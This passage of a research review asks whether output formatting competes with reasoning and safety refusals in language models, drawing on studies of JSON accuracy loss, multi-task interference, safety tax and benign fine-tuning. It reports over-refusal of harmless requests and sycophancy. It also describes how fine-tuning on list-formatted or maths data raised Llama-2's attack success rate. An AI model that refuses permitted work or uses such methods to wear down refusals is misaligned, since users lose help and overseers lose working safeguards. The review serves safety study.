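Most of Haiku's 36-point loss came from running out of tokens, and a larger limit reduced the loss to 4.7 points. The token limit did not cause GPT-4o-mini's 28-point loss, so that loss is the study's best evidence that formatting competes with other work within the model's computation. About 9 of the 28 points came from the longer instructions and 19 from the JSON.

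GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also fell as the schema grew, from 58.3% with a single reasoning field to 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full nested form. In the same set of runs, it scored 59.0% when reasoning freely, only 0.7 points higher than with the simplest schema, so brackets and quotation marks alone were not the problem. Fan acknowledges that each larger schema made the prompt longer, added fields and increased the nesting, so the experiment can't show which of these changes lowered accuracy.

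The light schema also helps reconcile the two studies. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku in JSON, and their mathematics schemas had only a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan also found no loss for Haiku with a single reasoning field. The large losses appeared only when the form was much more elaborate than the task needed.

### Inferring capacity from accuracy

Fan inferred a shortage of capacity from scores alone, so it is hard to predict which models have capacity to spare. Fan first measured a model's capability by its accuracy when reasoning freely, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on this measure (62.3% against 56.2%) and still lost more than twice as much accuracy when answering in JSON. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate when reasoning freely, but their losses in JSON were very different.

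Fan's second measure was the number of tokens a model needs. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. This measure is independent of the JSON scores, and it explains well why Haiku hit the token limit. It explains less about GPT-4o-mini, which did not hit the limit.

According to Fan, the format should lower performance only slightly on problems a model finds easy, most on problems near its limit, and only slightly again on problems far beyond it. Some results fit this pattern. JSON made no significant difference to the scores of any of the four main models on school mathematics. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and hardly changed on a harder set where it solved only 28.8% of the problems. However, the AIME result was based on 133 problems and was not statistically significant.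 The theory is also difficult to refute without an independent way to locate a model's limit, because it can account for both small and large drops.

The effect of JSON also depended on the subject, raising Haiku's score by 15 points on law questions and lowering it by 13 on physics questions. Fan suggests that the JSON fields helped Haiku go through the legal options one by one but interfered with long derivations in physics.

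The contrast between strong and weak models also depends on Sonnet's original score with the heaviest schema, which Fan could not reproduce. Sonnet later scored lower with that schema, while its scores with lighter schemas stayed the same. Fan suggests that changes on the servers of the company that runs Sonnet caused the drop, but nobody outside the company can check this. If the later scores are correct, Sonnet, the strongest of the four main models, also loses about 30 points under a heavy schema.

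### Reasoning first and formatting later

Letting a model reason before it formats its answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Fan asked GPT-4o-mini to reason freely and then produce JSON, its score rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to the 59.6% it reached without JSON. Tam and colleagues had already found that answering in free text and then converting the answer worked nearly as well as free text alone.

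Lee and colleagues had models answer freely in one call, then put the answer in the required format in a second. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Several models did better than in free text, so the second call may have let them correct mistakes as well as removing the burden of the format.

Other methods apply the same principle with constrained decoding. *Thinking Before Constraining* lets a model reason freely until a trigger turns on the grammar constraints, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* has the model write an unrestricted draft before converting it to the required format.

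A thinking phase before the answer also removed most of the loss on reasoning tasks, even though the format request was still in the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked whether the format was taking up the models' thinking. Sentences about formatting made up at most 3% of it, and questions that needed long thinking in free text also needed it in a set format, so the models apparently spent their thinking on the problem. Thinking did not help on writing tasks.

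Delayed formatting shows that a model has the knowledge and skill it needs, but not that a shortage of capacity caused the original loss. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, found a similar recovery where a shortage is a less likely cause. They asked models to answer ordinary questions without commas or without the word "the". When Llama-3.1-8B had to avoid commas, its answers shrank from an average of 685 tokens to 297, and graders found them much less thorough.

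When Llama wrote a normal answer first and then rewrote it without the banned item, it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to follow the ban from the start. Mistral-7B recovered almost as well, but Qwen-2.5-7B recovered only partly. Adding a second ban hardly made Llama's answers worse, which looks more like Llama switching to a brief style of answer than being gradually overloaded.

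The base versions of these models, which had no instruction training, showed only small changes in both directions. They have as many parameters as the trained versions, so a limit set by model size can't explain the difference. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that instruction training ties helpful answers to a few familiar patterns, and that a model gives a minimal answer when a ban disrupts those patterns.

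They could also predict the length of the trained models' answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. This is weaker evidence of a plan than it sounds, because prompts with a ban led to shorter answers, so the prediction may partly reflect whether the prompt contained a ban.

### Comparable prompts and different training

Yuan and colleagues used closely matched prompts to look for an effect of format. They tested GPT-4o in free text, JSON, XML and YAML on eight datasets, including mathematics, code and financial questions. They also varied the role that the prompt assigned to the model and combined the results across these versions, so that the outcome would not depend on one unusual prompt.

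They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of dataset and format, each counted twice because it was judged at two levels of statistical significance. Format had an effect in two pairs at the stricter level (p < 0.05) and three at the looser level (p < 0.1), while chance alone would produce about one and two. One of the effects was an improvement. GPT-4o's score on a task of joining the last letters of words rose from 94.0% to 97.7% when it answered in YAML.

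This result does not conflict with Fan's. Yuan and colleagues used a simple schema with fields for reasoning and an answer, and GPT-4o already scored above 94% on three of the datasets. Some real effects may also have been too small to detect. Smaller models were more sensitive to format, which had an effect in 7 of 24 cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected. The shared-capacity explanation predicts this order, but smaller models also failed more often to produce the format at all, and they were trained differently from GPT-4o.

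Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested the effect of training across 11 models. Constrained decoding often helped base models. It often made instruction-tuned models worse at generating text, but their classification performance held steady. Schall and de Melo attribute the loss to the constraint, which forces a tuned model away from the natural language it would otherwise produce and into wording to which it assigns a lower probability. Instruction training does not shrink a network, so the loss must come from what the tuned models had learned.

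### When the task is to name a colour

Asking for JSON changes a model's answers even when the task is trivial. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 simple prompts with no wrong answer, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the answer as a single word or inside a simple format. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" most often, in 41% of the plain answers and 64% of the JSON answers.

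Parikh used surprisal to measure how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other 43 models. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match. An answer that half of them gave scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter gave scores 2. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON. Some models also changed their favourites completely. In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5 never chose the colour cerulean in plain text but chose it every time in JSON.

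The differences between formats are hard to explain by the work that formatting takes. XML narrowed the range of answers about as much as JSON did, but YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the full set of prompts, even though CSV had the longest instruction. Putting the answer in square brackets made responses slightly more varied. If the work of formatting pushed models towards obvious answers, every format should have done so to some degree.

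Parikh's main explanation is that developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when using tools, so these formats bring out different behaviour from ordinary chat. Training text may also contribute, since data files tend to contain standard values. When the prompt asked for any word, YAML and CSV also narrowed the range of answers. Enforcing the JSON schema in software added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it.

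Choosing a colour is very different from refusing a harmful request, and only six of the 44 models showed individually significant changes. But choosing a colour should leave a model plenty of spare capacity, so a format can evidently change which answer a model gives without using up that capacity.

### Two tasks at once

If formatting and other work compete for capacity, a hard task should also make a model worse at formatting. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, such as ending with an exact phrase, and added other problems to the same prompt. The models followed the rule in 86 to 89% of cases without the extra problems, and in 67 to 72% with five mathematics problems added.

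Stating the rule prominently and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Mittal concludes that the rule had lost prominence as the models worked through the other tasks. If so, they had the capacity to follow it all along. But the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task, so some of the recovery may have come from the models having fewer tasks.

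Mittal also reports that a formatting rule cut the mathematics accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 93% to 27%. But the 93% is for a single problem without a rule, and the 27% is for three problems with a rule. When both conditions used a single problem, the rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points across the three models. With a formatting rule, o4-mini also did better on five problems (53.7%) than on three (26.7%), whereas a growing load should lower accuracy.

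Better controls can separate the effect of a second task from the effect of the longer prompt it requires. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), two models had to count items in a sequence while also solving another problem. The controls added a similar amount of text but much less work, for example by printing the first answer in the prompt. With the controls, the models could still count 90 to 103% as far as they could with no second task. In each model, one of the demanding problems lowered this limit more than the controls did.

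*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) used a similar control. Several models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar when they had to solve arithmetic while reading a sentence. The effect was smaller when the arithmetic was present but the models did not have to solve it. The paper interprets this as a loss of available resources and cites other research in which load weakened safety mechanisms.

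These two studies make it plausible that tasks can compete during a single answer. Neither tested whether writing JSON is demanding enough to have the same effect.

### How much work does refusing take?

The analogy with mathematics holds only if refusing also takes sustained work. A competition problem may need hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong. But a model can refuse in one sentence, and recent evidence suggests that refusal is often determined before the model generates any text.

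In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95, so the outcome was largely predictable before any visible reasoning. The signal had already risen sharply at the end of the prompt.

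Later thinking rarely changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut the thinking short at different points and had the model answer several times from each. After the first 20% of the thinking, answers from the same point almost always agreed on whether to refuse. The text sometimes switched between arguments for refusing and for complying, but 71 to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final answer.

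This timing makes it hard for Fan's mechanism to explain refusal. A model keeps track of brackets and fields as it writes. If the decision to refuse or comply is already fixed by the end of the prompt, that work comes too late to affect it. A request for a complicated format could still interfere while the model processes the prompt. Ri and colleagues did not test format demands, and being able to predict the decision early with a classifier does not prove that it can no longer change.

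Turning on thinking has had mixed effects on safety. In Ri and colleagues' tests, it left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts. Three of the four models became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became less likely to answer either. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that thinking raised the share of harmful answers in three Qwen3 models, for example from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that it made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier.

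A model's reasoning can even undo a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) measured the internal refusal signal in reasoning models with poor safety records and found that it dropped abruptly at the end of their thinking. Cutting the thinking short made these models refuse more often. A format that leaves no room for reasoning would therefore not necessarily weaken refusal, although it clearly hurts performance in mathematics. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer with a tool call, the model left out its reasoning and solved only 10% of the problems.

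Reasoning may matter more for telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a training method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them first. After this training, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, refused 83.6% of a set of harmless requests. The training may have taught it to refuse too readily, so this is only weak evidence that careful judgement needs more computation.

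Prompting a model to think more does not seem to supply that judgement. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts of models with different kinds of safety training. The changes were small and inconsistent, and the content of the training responses mattered more. Ri and colleagues found that inserting safety reminders into Olmo-3-7B's thinking cut the attack success rate from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38.0%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%. The reminders mainly made the model more cautious, not much better at recognising which requests were harmful.

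## When do two tasks trained in one network compete?

Two tasks compete when a network trained on both does worse on one of them than it would if trained on that one alone. Formatting and refusing could compete during training because both adjust the same parameters. Research on multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks, shows that a network can be too small to learn two tasks well. It also shows that tasks can harm each other even when the network has capacity to spare, so a loss of performance does not by itself show that the network is too small.

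### Learning several tasks together

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small networks in which each task had its own output but all tasks shared one layer of units. One network received a strip of 32 pixels from a simulated road and predicted the steering direction. Caruana gave it eight further outputs, including the number of lanes and the position of the road's left edge. Its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained only to steer, although both saw the same images.

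The extra tasks helped because they taught the shared layer more about roads. When Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' correct answers so that they no longer matched the images, the benefit disappeared. Combined networks still did better when they were larger than all the single-task networks put together, so the benefit did not come from the extra tasks using up spare units, which can stop a network from memorising its training examples.

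Researchers call such a benefit positive transfer, and they call it negative transfer when training on another task makes performance worse. Caruana saw a possible case of negative transfer when a robot's network learned to predict sensor readings at four distances. At 8 metres, its error was 0.165, compared with 0.183 for separate networks. At 1 metre, its error was 0.076, compared with 0.074, although that difference could have been chance. According to Caruana, performance often drops when the shared layer is much smaller than the combined size of the layers the tasks would use separately.

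Whether transfer counts as negative can depend on the size of the single-task networks used for comparison. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on five vision tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. A single network that learned all five did 19% worse than five separate networks of the same size. But the five networks together used five times as much computation. When Standley and colleagues shrank them so that their total computation matched the single network's, the single network did 0.34% better.

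The first comparison is the right one for finding out whether format training harms refusal in a given model, because it keeps the network's size fixed and changes only what the network learns. A developer who wants to save computation would choose the second.

### A shared layer that is too narrow

A toy model shows what a real shortage looks like. Suppose a network receives two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and must reproduce both. Its shared layer has a width of one, so it can pass on only a single weighted sum of the inputs:

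h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁² + b₂² = 1

Each output then multiplies h by a weight of its own. (Fixing the sum of the squares at one loses nothing, because the output weights can rescale h.) The best prediction of x₁ is b₁h, which leaves an average squared error of 1 − b₁². The best prediction of x₂ leaves 1 − b₂². Adding the two gives:

total error = 2 − (b₁² + b₂²) = 1

Training cannot bring the total error below 1. The network can reproduce x₁ perfectly and ignore x₂, or it can have an error of 0.5 on each. With a width of two, one unit can pass on x₁ and the other x₂, so the total error can reach 0.

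The layer is too narrow to avoid some loss, and the weight training gives to each task's errors determines which task has the higher loss. If errors on x₁ get even slightly more weight than errors on x₂, the best solution uses the whole layer for x₁.

The shortage also depends on how the tasks are related. If the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6, the lowest possible total error would be 0.4, and if they were identical it would be 0. There would also be no shortage if the network never needed both numbers at once. If one of them was zero on every input and the network only had to reproduce the other, a single unit computing x₁ + x₂ would do both tasks perfectly. A language model mostly handles format constraints and safety separately, but a harmful request that demands JSON makes it handle both at once.

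Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* that, for k linear regression tasks, a shared layer of width k or more lets every task reach the best solution it could have reached alone. But at that width the tasks don't have to share anything, so they may not help each other. A narrower layer forces them to share, which can help, but if the layer is too narrow, the tasks interfere.

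Wu and colleagues trained a small language network on six text-classification tasks and found that sharing a layer helped some tasks and hurt others, which is called negative transfer. The shared layer worked best at a width of 100, while the best single-task networks had a combined width of 1,205. Sharing raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%, and accuracy at recognising subjective sentences fell from 91.5% to 89.5%. A model's overall score could likewise improve while its refusals got worse.

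In this theory, the tasks' input data matters as well as the width of the shared layer. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with a shared layer of width one and pairs of tasks that had almost the same correct solution. One task could still harm the other if their input data varied along different directions. The harm shrank and could turn into a benefit as the task causing it gained more examples.

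The theorem covers linear regression, and nobody has worked out how much width formatting and refusing need. A language model's layers are typically thousands of numbers wide, but they also have to represent everything else about the text. The two behaviours would have to use much of that width before the model ran short of it, as the toy network does.

### Gradient conflict

Tasks can also interfere with each other because of how training changes the parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's error. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased, so training moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Each task has its own loss and gradient.

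Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) < 0

When two tasks' gradients have a negative dot product, a small gradient descent step for one task alone raises the loss on the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, and at some point in training its format gradient is (3, −1) and its safety gradient is (−1, 2). Their dot product is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5. Their lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine is −5 / √50, or about −0.71.

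Yu and colleagues' remedy, gradient surgery, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. For the format gradient, the calculation is:

g′ = g_format − [(g_format · g_safety) / ‖g_safety‖²] × g_safety = (3, −1) − (−5/5) × (−1, 2) = (2, 1)

The dot product of (2, 1) with the safety gradient is zero, so a small step based on it no longer opposes safety. The same operation turns the safety gradient into (0.5, 1.5). Adding the two altered gradients gives (2.5, 2.5), and a small step based on this sum lowers both losses. Adding the original gradients would have given (2, 1), which lowers the format loss and leaves the safety loss where it was. (To protect safety during fine-tuning, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, alter only the other task's gradient.)

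This conflict can occur in a model that has room for both tasks. Call the two parameters u and v, and let the losses be:

format loss = ½(3u − v)²

safety loss = ½(−u + 2v)²

At u = 0.6 and v = 0.8, the gradients are (3, −1) and (−1, 2), so they conflict. But both losses are zero when u and v are zero, so this model can do both tasks perfectly. Ordinary training on the sum of the losses reaches that point if the steps are small enough, and the conflict affects only the path the parameters take during training. In the network with the narrow layer, however, no setting of the parameters satisfies both tasks.

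Conflict between the two tasks' gradients that remains once training has settled is more suggestive of limited capacity, because a network that is too small may stop where the gradients cancel out. But contradictory training examples have the same effect. If some examples reward a model for filling in a form in response to a harmful request and others reward it for refusing the same request, no network of any size can satisfy both, because the objectives themselves compete.

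Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expect harm when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much larger than the other, so that it dominates the combined step. The loss must also curve sharply, so that the step helps the dominant task less than the gradients imply and hurts the other task more. In the invented example, the gradients have similar lengths, so neither dominates.

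Negative transfer can also occur with hardly any gradient conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network to predict several properties of alloys and found negative transfer between electrical resistivity and hardness. The average cosine between their gradients was −0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.028. An average that close to zero is better described as no conflict, although the paper interprets it as a slight one. The balance of the data seems to have mattered more. Hardness predictions were best with 5,000 resistivity samples and clearly worse with 25,000.

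### Does gradient surgery reduce competition?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from gradient surgery, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on a set of robot-control problems. Two studies from 2022 challenge the need for such methods. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared gradient surgery and several similar methods with simply adding up the losses and using standard regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. None of the special methods consistently did better than this simple method on image or control tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly as regularisation.

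In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a curve called the Pareto front, along which neither language can improve unless the other gets worse. Networks trained with gradient surgery and competing methods all landed on this curve. These methods produced a different balance between the languages, which the researchers could also have reached by changing the mix of examples.

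This matters for safety because a method that restores refusals may only have given them more weight. To show that the method reduced competition, researchers would have to show that it produced a better model than any ordinary mix of format and safety examples could, even with the ordinary training properly tuned. Xin and colleagues found that testing only a few learning rates (the size of the training steps) changed the results six to seven times as much as rerunning the training with different random numbers.

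When Xin and colleagues added layers to increase the network from 120 million to 187 million parameters, translation improved for both languages at every balance between them, which gradient surgery had not achieved. But a deeper network would probably have translated either language better on its own too. Without single-task networks of each size, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from reduced competition.

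The trade-off can also disappear when a network is tested on new material. Xin and colleagues found the usual trade-off on the training data with French and Romanian, for which there were only about 610,000 training examples. But on new sentences, one mix of examples was best for both languages.

### Interference and network size

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, included the missing comparison. They trained networks of four sizes on several languages, and compared each one with a network of the same size trained on a single language pair. Their measure of interference is:

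I = (L_single − L_multi) / L_single

L is the loss on test sentences. If the loss is 2.0 for the single-pair network and 2.1 for the multilingual one, I is −0.05, so the other languages raised the loss by 5%. A positive value means they lowered it.

These results are the clearest evidence in this literature that a shortage of capacity can cause interference. When the 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up 20% of the training data, networks with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference. The network with 176 million parameters showed none, and at about 705 million parameters the other languages clearly helped. More data from other languages made the two smallest networks worse but often made the larger ones better.

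Interference depended on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. A network with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish examples behaved much like one with a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of the examples. The size at which interference disappears therefore can't be applied to modern language models, which are much larger but also learn from far more text. That size also differed between tasks. When the networks translated into English rather than from it, only the smallest showed interference, and only with a great deal of data.

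Similarity between the languages made little difference when there was plenty of data. French is much closer to Spanish than Chinese is, but adding either had about the same effect on Spanish when the model trained on the full Spanish dataset. This suggests that formatting and refusing don't necessarily compete just because they are so different.

Some of the interference in larger networks came from the mix of training examples. Translation researchers often adjust this mix with a setting called temperature, T, sampling each language pair in proportion to the size of its dataset raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1, a dataset 99 times larger than another supplies 99 times as many examples. At T = 5, a common choice, it supplies only 2.5 times as many. Shaham and colleagues found that T = 5 caused substantial interference in networks large enough to avoid it, and that values of 1 or 2 usually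 worked better. Someone who tested only T = 5 could therefore mistake the effects of a poor mix for a shortage of capacity.

Results for vision tasks are more mixed. Standley and colleagues compared pairs of tasks in a network of about 4 million parameters and in one of 16.5 million. Training in pairs lowered performance by 1.15% on average in the smaller network and raised it by 13.54% in the larger, though much of that increase came from a few very large gains, mostly in finding edges. Pairing still worsened predictions of surface orientation in the larger network by 4.13% on average, only slightly less than the 4.82% in the smaller.

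The same task usually improved the tasks trained alongside it, so transfer can be positive in one direction and negative in the other. Format training could likewise weaken refusal even if safety training did not harm formatting. Standley and colleagues also found almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between how well pairs of tasks worked together in one network and how well the same pairs worked together in the other. A test of formatting and refusal in one small model may therefore reveal little about a larger one.

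### What safety training costs

Safety training adds another task to a network that has already learned to predict text. If the network is short of capacity, this training should make it worse at other tasks, and small networks should lose the most. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax.

Early results from Anthropic fitted this prediction. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest alignment methods did not harm the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used human ratings to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. After this training, small models did worse on a set of knowledge and language tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters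 did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it contained a few. On programming tests, small models also got worse and large ones improved.

Bai and colleagues note that the training data may also explain this pattern. Raters had been talking to models with 52 billion parameters, so the data may have suited large models better. The models learned to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so their scores don't isolate any loss in performance from learning to refuse.

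Another experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closer to isolating competition for capacity. They trained preference models, which score answers and supply the reward for training an assistant, on the combined loss L_helpful + λ × L_harmless. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The two objectives were opposed, because models trained on one alone did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models learned both better, perhaps because they were better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones.

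By contrast, large preference models learned to judge summaries without losing any performance on helpfulness or harmlessness. Formatting a harmless answer is probably more like summarising, which does not particularly conflict with safety.

Recent work on reasoning models shows that the tax has not disappeared. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored safety but weakened its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as a change in reasoning performance J:

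Δ = J(after safety training) − J(before safety training)

A negative Δ is a tax. Δ compares one model before and after safety training, not a network trained on two tasks with a network trained on one. A network that learns safety second may overwrite some of its reasoning skill even if it could have learned both together. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as this kind of forgetting.

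Other recent papers try to reduce the tax by changing the training examples. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), earlier work found a better trade-off when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. The paper's method refines the examples to be closer to what the model would write. If different examples can lower the tax in the same network, at least part of it did not come from a lack of capacity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic examples about AI behaviour during pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

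Newer studies do not find that larger models are reliably safer or that they lose less performance when made safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general correlation between size and safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. These trends may reflect differences in training as well as size.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses "safety tax" differently, to mean the extra refusals that models give to sensitive questions about culture. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. Across 17 models, this gap did not correlate significantly with the number of parameters (r = 0.169, p = 0.517), but in two families it grew with each further stage of training. Sometimes a model refused a question even though its internal probabilities matched people's answers.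 The model still had the knowledge, so these refusals are not evidence that safety training had crowded it out.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures how much effort it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same safety target. If N is the size of the model, the effort is modelled as:

B(N) = aN^α

When α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. A model ten times larger therefore needed slightly less computation to correct false answers and about three times as much to correct risky attitudes. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, α was estimated at 0.89, but the result was inconclusive. In the two clearer cases, effort also rose faster among the larger models than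 among the smaller ones.

These figures concern the cost of training, and Canale did not measure refusal in the Qwen models. The paper also includes a simulation that assumes each safety correction reduces a model's capacity for other abilities, much as the shared-capacity explanation does. But Canale points out that corrections in real training do not lock parameters away.

### What would count as competition for capacity?

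To show that formatting and safety compete for capacity, researchers would need to compare networks of the same size with the same pretraining. One group would learn to refuse harmful requests, and the other would learn a range of formatting tasks at the same time. Both groups would need the same refusal examples, including refusals in JSON, and the test schemas would need a field for declining. Otherwise a model might fail to refuse only because it wasn't trained on refusals in that format, or because the schema had no place for one.

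The training data would also have to be consistent. If any formatting examples reward the model for fulfilling harmful requests, they train it to refuse less. Researchers would then vary the share of safety examples, as Xin and colleagues did with French, and plot refusal against formatting accuracy. If a better mix eliminates the loss of refusals, the loss came from how training weighted the two tasks. If no mix lets the combined network match both the refusals of a network trained only to refuse and the formatting of one trained only to format, a shortage of capacity becomes plausible.

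The next test would be to vary network size while keeping the data the same. If the tasks compete for capacity, the gap between the combined and single-task networks should shrink as the networks grow, as it did for Shaham and colleagues. Improvement in the combined network alone would not be enough, since larger networks tend to be better at each task separately. The gap should also widen as the schemas become more complex, even when the content of the requests stays the same. Conflicting gradients could help explain how the drop in performance arose, but they could not replace these comparisons.

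A shortage of capacity during training would still differ from a shortage during a single answer, which is the kind that makes elaborate formats reduce accuracy. Researchers could separate the two by giving the network that never practised formatting the same harmful requests in prose and in JSON. If it refuses less often in JSON, even though it learned refusals in that format, formatting practice cannot have displaced the refusals, and the cause must be how the network handles the request.

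The fine-tuning experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues restored refusals with little damage to the format, but they do not provide such a test. Both used the same small Llama model, and neither included elaborate schemas, where a shortage of capacity would be most likely to appear.

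## Does training on formatted data weaken refusals?

Training on formatted data can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method, and a few refusal examples can reverse it, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

Benign fine-tuning is further training on data with no harmful content. Companies use it to adapt a finished model to their own work, often with examples in one fixed form, such as a label or a short list. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on data such as Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of instructions and answers, can weaken safety. Later studies have tried to identify which examples cause this.

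### Lists and mathematics

*What is in Your Safe Data?* searched for the damaging examples by comparing gradients. If a harmless example and a harmful one call for similar changes to a model's parameters, training on the harmless one may also teach the model to comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave each harmless example z a score:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the gradient for the example, g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing. They also tried a simpler method that compared the model's activations at the end of each answer.

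They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples from Alpaca and tested it on 520 harmful requests. Before this training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%.

| 100 training examples | ASR after training |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 3.8% |
| Activations most like those for harmful examples | 71.0% |
| Random requests for lists | 39.4% |
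| Random mathematics problems | 56.3% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%, about the same as training on the most damaging harmless examples. All of the top matches by activation had answers in lists or bullet points. Of the 100 examples with the highest gradient scores, 45 asked for a list. When the researchers used hate speech as the harmful reference, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions.

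This pattern alone doesn't show that the format weakened refusals. The researchers had picked examples that resembled harmful ones, and harmful answers often consist of numbered steps, so the search could have returned lists even if something else weakened refusals. Random lists and mathematics problems also weakened refusals more than a random mix did, but they differ from the mix in subject as well as format.

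The rewriting experiment avoids this problem because it used the same random examples and changed only the form of the answers, sometimes only by adding "1." at the start. The format was therefore a cause of the damage in this model. Some of the measured increase could come from the grader, GPT-3.5, if it rated numbered steps as more useful than the same content in prose.

The difficulty of writing a list can't explain such a large effect, since adding "1." takes almost no work. Training on mathematics weakened refusals even more than training on ordinary lists, and several of the mathematics answers printed in the paper are just a number. The researchers suggest that the training may change how the model begins its answers, for example from an apology to the first item of a list. Llama-2-7B-Chat depends heavily on its opening words to refuse, so this small change could have a large effect.

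The 13-billion-parameter version of the same model was no more robust, contrary to what the shared-capacity explanation predicts. Random examples raised its ASR to 28.8%, compared with 13.0% for the smaller model, and the examples picked by activation raised it to 71.8%.

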